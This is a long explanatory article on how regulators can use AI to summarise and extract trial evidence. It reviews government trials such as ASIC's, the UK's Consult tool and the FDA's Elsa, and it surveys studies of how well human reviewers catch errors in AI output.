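An early government test compared AI summaries with human ones. In January and February 2024, Amazon Web Services ran a trial for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services. According to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, the trial used five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Meta's Llama2-70B had to summarise what they contained about ASIC, recommendations and more regulation, with page references and context.

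Five ASIC employees scored summaries written by AI and by humans without being told that AI had written any of them. The human summaries scored 61 out of 75 and the AI's scored 35, as Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reported. The assessors found wrong information, missed points and odd choices of emphasis in the AI's summaries, and generally agreed that these could create more work because someone would have to check them. ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told senators that the AI's summary "wasn't misleading, but it was bland". According to Amazon's draft report, however, some of the summaries had contained misleading information.

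The blind scoring was a strength, though three of the five assessors said afterwards that they had suspected an AI trial. The sample was tiny, and the team spent only a week adjusting the model and its instructions. Llama2-70B is also very old, so the scores don't show how a current model would perform. ASIC's *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* now lists summarisation in compliance and fraud detection among its uses of AI, along with systems that make recommendations to human decision-makers.

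### Sorting responses to consultations

Regulators and ministries also have to summarise public responses to consultations. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for the civil service, has developed a tool called Consult to sort the responses. Consult proposes a list of themes for each question, officials edit and approve the list, and a language model then assigns themes to every response. The summary is largely a count of how often each theme occurs.

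*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested the AI tool Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as injectable fillers. Officials left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and the F1 score was 0.76 when the officials' choices were treated as correct. Most themes moved by less than one place in the order, on average.

Consult was much weaker at flagging points that the list of themes did not cover. It used the label "Other" 47 times, compared with 793 times for officials. Some of the officials' uses were mistakes or a way to file negative comments, and officials later thought an earlier, longer list had covered many of the rest. Consult had condensed that list, but officials saw both versions before they approved the themes.

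In a larger test, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that reviewers left 73% of Consult's assignments unchanged. The F1 score between Consult and a reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. The Incubator concluded that Consult performed at least as well as a human process.

That conclusion is too strong for the study's design. Reviewers saw Consult's themes already ticked and changed them if they disagreed, so anyone who clicked "save" without thinking counted as agreeing. The median time per response was 19 seconds. The comparison between reviewers has the same flaw, because both reviewers started from Consult's ticks. Two people who edit the same draft separately will often end up further from each other than either is from the draft, even if the draft is poor. A fairer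 test would have people assign themes without seeing Consult's.

Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, which suggests that Consult missed themes about three times as often as it assigned wrong ones. They also marked about 3,200 responses (4.5%) as raising a topic not on the list, an option that Consult did not have.

People can reduce such errors by developing the list of themes from the material themselves. DeRegnaucourt et al. (2026) had GPT-4o apply themes that people had written. Across 2,352 decisions, the model wrongly applied a theme in 2.4% and missed one in 1.2%. Average agreement was 96%, though Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71.

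Citing strong results in early tests, the UK government announced that it would soon use Consult on major consultations. Officials would review the themes and search the sorted responses, but would not review every response individually. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn which opinions are most common, since a few hundred misplaced responses will rarely change their order. But a safety review also needs to find rare harms. When the Incubator for AI compared the rankings, it excluded themes found in fewer than 5% of responses to a question. The nine liver patients are 3% of those who took the gout tablet, so a summary with a similar cutoff could leave them out.

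### Elsa's errors and the FDA's replies

The FDA's own AI tool, Elsa, drew complaints within two days of its launch in June 2025. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* that Elsa had named a former commissioner as the current one. Its underlying model had no information from after April 2024. But a reviewer who had uploaded test reports and asked Elsa about them checked the answers and found only two minor mistakes.

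Later that month the FDA's Jeremy Walsh told an industry conference that Elsa had to cite its sources when staff worked on documents, and that "it can't hallucinate". According to Regulatory Focus' *FDA* (2025), he afterwards narrowed the claim, saying that Elsa could not hallucinate if staff used it with document libraries and it was forced to cite them. Without the libraries, he said, it could hallucinate like any other language model.

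On 23 July CNN published accounts from six current and former FDA officials. Three employees told CNN that Elsa, the agency's generative AI tool, had invented studies or misrepresented real research, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). One source said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Two said that Elsa could not yet help with review work, according to PharmExec's *Can AI Accelerate Clinical Review at FDA?* (2025).

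Commissioner Marty Makary replied that he had not heard those specific concerns. He acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate and stressed that staff did not have to use it. The health department, which oversees the FDA, told Engadget that CNN had taken the FDA's information out of context and had led its story with "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version.

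These accounts are largely compatible. The invented studies may have come from staff who asked Elsa general questions without a document library, which would fit Walsh's explanation. The reviewer who got only two minor mistakes from Elsa had given it the documents. Walsh's narrower claim still goes too far, though. Forcing a model to cite a library can stop it from citing studies that don't exist, but it can still cite a real page for something the page does not support, turn "may have caused" into "caused", or leave out three patients.

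The time pressure that the anonymous official described is also hard to reconcile with the speed the FDA was promoting. At the launch, Makary quoted a reviewer who said that a task that used to take two to three days now took six minutes. Depending on the task, six minutes may be enough to check a few citations, but not to reread material that previously took days to work through.

All of these reports concern early versions of Elsa. The FDA has since released version 4.0 and changed the underlying model, so the 2025 complaints don't show how often the tool is wrong now. Neither those complaints nor the reviewer's favourable check measured the old version's error rate. In a 2025 client note quoted by PharmExec, the law firm Hogan Lovells asked whether the FDA had benchmarks for Elsa and how it defined success. An answer for the current version would need to include how often it omits something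 important and how often it makes something up.

### Getting a usable summary

A reviewer can prevent some of these errors by writing the questions before the model summarises anything. For the liver findings, the physician might ask how many patients in each group had raised enzymes, how many stopped treatment because of them, what happened to each of those patients afterwards and whom the trial excluded. Asking about each patient makes the answer less likely to cover six and omit the other three. The reviewer can also spot an unanswered question more easily than a topic missing from a fluent summary.

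The reviewer then gives the model the original documents and, as with extraction, asks for the page and exact words behind each claim. The instruction should specify what to keep, such as the number of patients, the length of the trial and qualifiers such as "may" or "possibly". It should also ask for results in the past tense, which Peters and Chin-Yee recommend so that a finding about one trial isn't presented as a general truth. The reviewer shouldn't rely on a general request to avoid inaccuracies instead, because it made most of the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested perform worse.

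The physician needs to ask for contrary findings and limitations separately, preferably in a new chat so that the first summary doesn't influence the answer. The request could be: "List every result in this report that counts against the drug, every planned analysis with no reported result, every limitation and every statement expressed as uncertain. Give page numbers." Anything on the resulting list that isn't in the summary is a possible omission. A short list is only weak evidence that little was left out.

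The physician still has to read in full the pivotal documents, those on which the decision mainly rests. For the gout tablet, these would include the main trial's plan, its report, and the case histories of the nine patients. AI summaries are more useful for the rest of the dossier, such as older animal studies that support a point nobody disputes. If liver damage in rats appears in one of those summaries, that study becomes pivotal too, and the physician should read it.

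A summary of the liver finding that followed this procedure might read: "In a 26-week trial that excluded people with liver disease, nine of 300 patients on the tablet and one of 300 on placebo stopped treatment because their liver enzymes had risen. Levels returned to normal in six of the nine, and the other three did not come back for testing. The tablet may have caused the rise (trial report, page 187)." The summary is about as long as the original passage because nearly every detail affects how worried the director should be. The model saves the physician little writing here, so most of the time saved will have to come from less important parts of the dossier.

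## Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

Using AI to extract or summarise evidence depends on a person comparing the output with the source and noticing errors. Researchers have tested whether people do notice, usually by giving them outputs with known errors and measuring the share they catch, called the detection rate. It ranges from about four in five, for a garbled number shown beside the table it came from, to about one in five, for wrong suggestions given to inexperienced radiologists. Most participants were doctors, teachers or people doing paid tasks online, so the figures need some adjusting before they can be applied to regulators.

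### Checking emissions figures

The experiment most like checking an extraction form used greenhouse-gas figures. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people for short tasks. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, one at a time. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant had to decide whether it was correct. Scope 3 covers a company's indirect emissions, such as those from business travel, but not those from the electricity it buys. Every screen listed the rules for a correct value, and experts had already worked out the right answers.

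The researchers wrote the values by hand instead of using an AI, so that everyone faced the same errors, and based the wrong values on mistakes that language models had made on such tables. They scored participants only on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value and three with a correct one. Participants averaged between 66% and 68% correct, compared with the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every value and the 43% by accepting every value.

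How often they caught an error depended heavily on its type:

| Error in the AI's value | Share caught | Comparable error in the gout dossier |
|---|---|---|
| Confused digits or an invented number | 82% | 14 dropouts instead of 41 |
| A real number from the wrong year or scope | About 77% | 18 dropouts, from the placebo column, instead of 41 |
| A value that breaks the rules | 31% | 174 successes instead of 150 |

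People could find the first two types of error by checking the value against the table. To find the third, they also had to apply the rules, such as the one that a figure must cover the whole company. The error in the gout trial's main result is of the third type, because 174 does appear on the page.

Participants also rejected correct values. The AI's figure for a table from BlackBerry was right, but recognising that required knowing two different ways to count emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

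The researchers also required some participants to type in the correct value whenever they flagged a wrong one, while others only had to flag it. Those who had to type flagged fewer values and accepted more wrong ones, a tendency that Beck and colleagues call weak. They also rejected fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, accuracy was about the same in both groups. The typing requirement did no harm by the study's own measure of accuracy, although the abstract presents it as harmful, which it would be in a safety review.

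Accuracy is a poor measure for a regulator, however. Let p be the share of values that are wrong, d the detection rate, and f the share of correct values that people reject by mistake. Then

accuracy = p × d + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

In the experiment, p was 4/7, so catching errors made up more than half of the score. With a good extraction tool, p might be 1/100. Accuracy would then depend almost entirely on f, and a physician who accepted everything would be 99% accurate without catching any errors. A requirement that made reviewers flag less often could therefore look like an improvement.

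This is a problem for any agency that wants its staff to log each correction in detail, because only those who find an error have to do the extra work. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether values are correct and another fix those the first group flags. A small team could get some of the same benefit by letting the physician flag a value with one click and fill in the details later.

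Attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in a survey that appeared unrelated. The more sceptical half accepted fewer wrong values. They also rejected more correct ones, but were more accurate overall. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI, so an agency that recruits reviewers without asking their views on AI may get people who perform similarly. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, and sceptics may differ in other ways, although the pattern held after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

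Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of the £1.95 they earned for the task, if they finished in the most accurate tenth, but they did no better than the rest. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been trying hard and not known the answer. It also didn't matter whether the AI's first three values were all right or all wrong. That is mildly reassuring about first impressions, but the session covered only ten tables, and a reviewer may use the same tool for years.

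People spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong value and 55 seconds on tables with a right one, so wrong values didn't seem to make them slow down. The experiment had no group that read the tables without AI suggestions, so it can't show whether people would have extracted the figures more accurately by themselves.

### Wrong grades and biased recommendations

Everyone in that experiment believed the values came from AI, so it could not test whether people let a machine's mistakes pass more easily than a person's. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* with 1,339 teachers in Greece, who had about 20 years of experience on average. Each teacher saw a piece of student work, a checklist showing which of its five answers were right, and a grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and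 others that an AI system had. The grade was always wrong, because the student had either four right answers and deserved an 8, or one right answer and deserved a 2.

The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. For the student who deserved an 8, a teacher who kept the 5 was three points off. On average, teachers' grades for this student were off by 1.4 points when the 5 was attributed to a colleague and 1.6 when it was attributed to AI, a difference of 0.2 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and location, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.3 points and so report that the error was 22% larger for AI. A computer had assigned the labels at random, so either figure is defensible, and both differences are modest on a ten-point scale.

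It seems more concerning that the teachers didn't fully correct the grade, whoever had given it. The checklist practically gave them the answer, yet their grades were still about one and a half points off. Some may have had their own view of what the work deserved, and the study had no comparison group that graded without first seeing a 5.

For the student who deserved a 2, the label made no significant difference. But teachers were further from the fair grade than in the harsh case, by 1.9 points with the human label and 1.8 with the AI label. Some of this may be kindness to a weak student, which is hopefully rarer among drug reviewers. If regulators have a similar tendency, however, they would leave errors that favour the applicant uncorrected.

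It is unclear why the AI label mattered. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh AI seemed more competent, but they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both cases, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. The teachers gave these ratings after grading, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the AI to fit what they had just done.

Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Megalokonomou as saying that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant". This can be consistent with Beck and colleagues' seemingly opposite finding, because they compared sceptical people with enthusiastic ones, while the Greek study compared two labels within a group that on the whole distrusted AI. Such a group can defer to AI on average while its most sceptical members defer less. The label's effect was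 clearest among teachers who were younger, more highly educated or more confident with technology, which fits the results from the emissions task, although the differences between subgroups were uncertain.

Unlike grading, choosing between job candidates often has no fair answer. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to pick candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI that had racial preferences. Without recommendations, people's choices showed little bias, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). When the AI was severely biased, they followed its picks around 90% of the time. An official choosing factories to inspect from a ranked list is in a similar position, because nothing in the files shows that the order is wrong.

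### Doctors and faulty drafts

Doctors are a better comparison for drug reviewers, many of whom are doctors themselves. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one addressed all four. Even so, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

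*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 20 doctors reviewing AI-drafted patient messages sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors missed each error, so in roughly three cases out of ten a doctor edited the draft but left the error in. An agency that treats edits as proof of checking would have counted these cases as successes. The sample is small, and the doctors received no drafts written by human colleagues for comparison.

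Training does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, involved 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six answers. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those with unaltered advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. They also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

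The average probably understates the effect of each wrong answer, because both groups received the same kind of advice in the other three cases. If the whole loss came from the three cases with planted errors, it was about 28 points in those cases. Every doctor had access to AI advice, so the trial doesn't show how they would have done without any.

Experience helps more, but how much it helps varies. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced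 ones. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group was thus more than twice as likely as the least experienced to rate a mammogram correctly, but still got more than half wrong.

### Errors inside a good summary

A reviewer who edits an AI summary has to find a mistake among sentences that are mostly right. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the records of 100 admissions at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. Each patient's hospital stay was summarised twice, once by a physician and once by a language model. Ten resident physicians (doctors in training) spent ten minutes on the patient's record and three minutes editing each summary, without knowing whether a physician or the model had written it. Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions.

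The residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI's accounts and 44.8% in the physicians'. Their edits also changed the meaning of the AI's accounts less, by 2.4% compared with 4.9%. The senior physicians judged the edited AI accounts more complete and about as concise and cohesive, but found more confabulations, or invented details, in them, a difference of about one point on a ten-point scale. Overall scores were similar, so the AI's drafts were good starting points. That may partly explain why the residents edited them less, but the lighter editing also left false statements in the final text.

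The lead author, William Small, has linked the results to automation bias, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review. But the residents didn't know which accounts came from AI, so they can't have been deferring to a machine. Polished writing or a lack of time is a more likely explanation. Subramanian and Rosner (2025) point out in their commentary, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, that the residents had never met these patients and that ten minutes with the record may have been too short to detect subtle errors. A director who reads the assessment of the gout tablet has also never met the patients, and may spend less than ten minutes on the trial report.

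A more recent trial at Stanford, using a newer model, had more encouraging results. Eleven senior hospital doctors used summaries from a tool based on Gemini 2.5 Pro in their everyday work for ten weeks, and the summaries had little potential for harm, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. However, *MedAgentBrief* explains that the main measure was harm reported by the doctors. If a doctor missed an invented detail, it would not appear in the results.

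People may also judge a summary by its general quality when someone asks them whether all of it is accurate. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, examined four collections of summaries that people had already labelled as faithful to their source or not. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. If each of n sentences gets a score sᵢ of 1 when the source supports it and 0 when it does not, the strict rule is

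faithful = min(s₁, …, sₙ)

A summary with two good sentences and one bad one scores 0 under this rule, but its average is 0.67. The researchers had five small language models score every sentence, then compared both methods with human labels. On two of the four collections, the average matched the human labels better for all five models. On the other two, it did so for three of the five, which is weak evidence in favour of the average.

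The researchers then looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. These made up between 2% and 40% of the faithful summaries, depending on the collection. A person checked 78 of the flagged sentences against the source and confirmed that 61 were wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not run an experiment on readers, and the people who wrote the original labels may have been careless or had different instructions. But the result is plausible, and it matters more as summaries get longer. If each sentence has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, a 30-sentence summary has only a 55% chance of containing no error. A physician could correctly judge such a summary to be basically accurate and still pass on the false sentence saying that the tablet caused no lasting liver damage.

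Even the strict rule ignores omissions, because it scores only the sentences that a summary contains.

### People who ignore good advice

In other studies, people relied too little on AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with professional radiologists, found that they gave AI predictions too little weight and that the predictions did not always improve their performance. Fact-checkers who could see an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true similarly gave it too little weight. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone, according to an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

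In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors diagnosed up to six written cases each. Those who could use a language model scored a median of 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it would have done better by accepting its answers without question.

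These results contradict the idea that people accept whatever a machine produces. They are less reassuring about oversight, because a good reviewer has to accept right outputs and reject wrong ones, and general distrust makes people reject more of both. A physician who rejected a fifth of all outputs at random would catch only 20% of the wrong ones, and most of the rejected outputs would be right. The radiologists who underused good predictions and those who followed bad suggestions could both have had trouble telling right outputs from wrong ones.

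The most direct evidence on officials comes from the Netherlands. In three experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested whether people were more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert when other information suggested that it was wrong. The first two experiments tested members of the public, and the third tested 1,345 civil servants. None found that people followed the algorithm more. This is good evidence that civil servants do not defer to a machine just because it is a machine, but it does not show that they catch its mistakes, since they could follow a bad prediction equally often from either source. The third experiment also took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits, so the civil servants may have been unusually wary.

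Doctors also seem choosier about AI drafts at work than in simulations. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients and reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always edited those they did use. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a ten-month study of more than 55,000 patient messages, in which clinicians used the available drafts about 20% of the time. Biro and colleagues' simulation may therefore overstate how many faulty replies reach patients. But the pilots didn't measure how many errors remained in the drafts that clinicians used, and many doctors in the simulation edited the draft but left the error in.

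Reviewers can also distrust the wrong texts. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 readers with expertise in machine learning rated research abstracts written by people, by a language model or by both. The readers were confident that they could tell which were which, but they could not do so reliably. They preferred the abstracts they believed a person had written. The study measured readers' opinions of the abstracts, not whether they found errors, but it suggests that a reviewer who is suspicious of AI needs to know which passages AI wrote.

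The FDA staff who described checking Elsa's answers, or distrusting those they had no time to check, were clearly wary of errors. We can't calculate a detection rate from their accounts, because nobody knows which errors they missed. Elsa was also new at the time and had already made embarrassing mistakes, and staff may check less as it improves.

### How far the results apply to regulators

None of these experiments had reviewers check AI output against a dossier, so applying the results to regulatory reviewers requires judgement. Experienced reviewers would probably do much better than Beck and colleagues' participants at catching errors that break a rule of their own field. They might do about as well as those participants at checking copied values, provided the tool shows the source page. There is less reason to expect them to do better than the doctors at checking long summaries, because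 expertise helps little if reviewers don't open the source pages.

Regulators' main advantage is their knowledge. People failed at the emissions task largely where it required an understanding of how companies count emissions, and a drug agency's statistician knows why it matters whether an analysis treats dropouts as failures. But the radiologists' results suggest that expertise reduces the problem without removing it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong AI outputs. It also describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice. Regulatory teams divide the work by discipline, so a toxicologist who reads an AI summary of the clinical trials to save time is reading it as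 a non-specialist.

Long dossiers make errors harder for reviewers to catch. In the experiments, the evidence needed to find an error was usually on the same screen or in a short file, but in a new drug application it may be in an appendix to a report in another module. According to the same review, people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. A reviewer who would catch a wrong number with the source table beside it may accept that number if finding the table takes 15 minutes.

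Deadlines are harder to compare, because the residents had three minutes to edit a summary, while an FDA team has about ten months for a standard review of a new drug. Ten months should be enough to check extracted data. A form with 70 fields for each of five trials has 350 values. At the 48 seconds that people spent on each of the later emissions tables, checking all of them would take less than five hours, assuming every value comes with a link to the right page. Checking summaries would take much longer.

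Reviewers also have more at stake than someone earning £1.95 on a website. They sign their assessments, and a mistake could harm patients, which should make them more careful. But lawyers have professional responsibilities too, and some have still filed documents that cite cases invented by AI. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports dismissed appeals and fines, and describes a pattern of people trusting AI's answers even though they know it can be wrong. We can't tell from these cases how often lawyers catch invented citations, because the ones they catch never reach a judge.

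The biggest difference between these studies and a drug agency's reviews may be how rare the errors are. The AI's output was wrong in four of the seven emissions values that counted, three of six diagnoses for the doctors with altered advice, 12 of the last 40 mammograms and four of 18 replies to patients. A drug agency would soon stop using a tool that was wrong so often. Current models make fewer mistakes than the ones in most of these studies, so reviewers have fewer errors to miss. But people who search for something rare, such as a weapon in a baggage scan, tend to miss a larger share of cases than people who find it often. A physician who has checked 200 values from the gout trials and found them all correct has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and will probably check it less carefully.

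## Checking an AI output against its source

A physician who has checked 200 correct values will expect the next one to be right. An agency can't prevent that, but it can choose what the tool shows beside each value. The tool could open the whole trial report, show a few passages that seem relevant, or show another model's explanation of why the value is right. The explanation is the quickest to read, but in the experiment that compared all three, it led people to accept most of the wrong answers.

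### What to show beside the answer

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, five per article, to questions such as where the study took place and what it found. The AI's original answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones and edited them to match the style of the rest. About 30% of the answers people checked were wrong.

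One group of 54 could open the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as the closest match to the words of the field and the answer. The third saw an explanation that the instructions attributed to "a different AI", although the same model had written both the answers and the explanations. The prompt instructed the model to justify the answer, but the model sometimes gave reasons against a wrong one.

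| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Acceptance rate | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Detection rate (derived) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct answers accepted (derived) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

People who read explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, whereas a perfect checker would have accepted only the 70% that were correct. This suggests that explanations are not the best choice, even though they look best on speed and accuracy alone. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

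The last two rows follow from the others. Let a be the share of wrong answers that people accept, and c the share of correct answers that they accept. Then

acceptance = 0.7c + 0.3a

accuracy = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − a)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes c and gives

a = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

For the explanation group, a is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.6, so they caught only about 40% of the errors. These rates are approximate, because 30% was an average and the researchers excluded some responses. But they are consistent with Irons and colleagues' comparison of accuracy on the wrong answers alone, in which the explanation group did worse than the whole-article group by 1.18 standard deviations and worse than the passage group by 1.78, both very large differences.

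Overall accuracy hides this because the explanation group accepted nearly everything, and seven in ten answers were correct. If only 1% of answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, accuracy would be about 98% with explanations, 91% with the whole article and 84% with passages. An agency that chose its display by accuracy would then choose explanations, even though people shown them accepted six in ten wrong answers.

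Passages also have a drawback, because people who saw them rejected 16% of the correct answers. At that rate, the 350 values from five gout trials would produce about 55 false alarms. For each one, the physician would check a page and find that it supports the value, which wastes a minute or so but does no harm.

People had little sense of how well they were doing. Average confidence was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 in every group. The explanation group trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages, but it trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than they did. Asking reviewers whether a display helps them would therefore not reveal the problem.

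The participants were members of the public with no stake in the data, and a physician would see through some of the explanations that fooled them. An explanation written to defend the answer is also close to the worst case, and Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that give the case for and against the answer. The passage group also could not open the article, and a real tool should always let users do so.

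That matters most for complex answers. When the answer was a place or a technology, the display made no significant difference to accuracy. With lists and summaries, people who had the whole article were the most accurate, although their lead over the passage group could be due to chance. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) points to a likely reason. It tested methods for ranking the most useful evidence first and found that three sentences or fewer were enough to verify most claims. But the best ranking score was only 0.52 for claims that needed at least three sentences, compared with 0.94 for claims that needed one. A reviewer may be able to check a dose against three passages, but a claim such as "the tablet was well tolerated" could depend on ten.

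A search based on the AI's answer can also find support for a mistake. If the tool reports 174 successes in the gout trial, the search will tend to return the row that contains 174, which is the wrong analysis. Searching by the definition of the field, and showing that definition next to the result, would be safer. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes SCILIRE, an extraction tool with a sensible set of displays. It retrieves three paragraphs, gives an AI explanation only if the user asks for one, and shows how closely each value matches the source text, although 174 would still pass that text match.

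### Recording a view before seeing the AI's

A reviewer can write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, to avoid being led by it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people who read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty. A fictitious AI gave its opinion on three cases and was wrong about the last. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's opinion, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the opinion first.

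The first group's advantage didn't last. When they then saw the AI's wrong opinion and gave a final verdict, only 43.2% were right, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2% at the same stage. Few people in either group adopted the AI's view outright, but 67 of the 150 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, halfway between the AI's opinion and the evidence. The early advantage also disappeared in a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases.

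The tool should save the reviewer's first answer, and the reviewer should settle any difference between that answer and the AI output by going back to the source. For example, a physician who thinks a tablet probably caused a patient's liver problem, and then reads an AI output to the contrary, should reopen the case history before changing "probably" to "possibly". Agudo and colleagues would go further and have a third party settle such differences.

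Other evidence on judging first is mixed. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that measures that make people think for themselves, such as deciding before they see the AI's answer, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but users tended to like the more effective designs less. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians, those who consulted an AI first scored 3 percentage points higher on diagnosis than those who used it as a second opinion, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups scored higher than clinicians without AI. Judging first protects against the AI's errors, but it may not raise overall scores like these, which depend mostly on the cases where the AI is right.

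The order of reading also matters for summaries. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate products from Amazon, such as a camera and a dog leash, using customer reviews and an AI summary. The summary influenced people more if they read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either order. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them. Rating consumer products is very different from assessing a drug, but a reviewer loses little by reading the main results before the summary.

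Reviewers should check an AI output against its source early, while they still have time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found that medical professionals shifted their judgements towards the AI's predictions, and did so more under time pressure. Those who reported more experience relied on the AI less.

### Checking one sentence at a time

People who judge a whole summary at once may overlook a false sentence because the rest is good. Checking each sentence separately makes such errors harder to miss. *LongEval* (2023) found that people agreed with each other more when they judged long summaries in small units than when they gave one overall rating. In *FABLES* (2024), people who had read a whole book checked summaries of it claim by claim. On the 115 claims that two readers checked, they agreed 91.3% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62.

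Two readers can agree because both missed the same error, so neither study shows how many errors this method catches. With this method, a second reader does at least know which sentence to look at. The readers in *FABLES* also knew the entire source, which few drug reviewers do. Someone who has read only the cited pages can confirm what a sentence says but may not know what it left out.

### A second reader

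Systematic reviewers have long used a second reader, who either checks the first reader's answers or extracts the data independently so that the two can compare results. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes a comparison on 30 trials in which independent extraction produced significantly fewer errors than checking but took 49 minutes longer on average. The combined results of the trials hardly changed, so many of the extra errors probably made little difference.

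An AI could replace one of the two readers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this using more than 41,000 existing human judgements from ten datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to fake videos. In all ten, the arrangement was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, and it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

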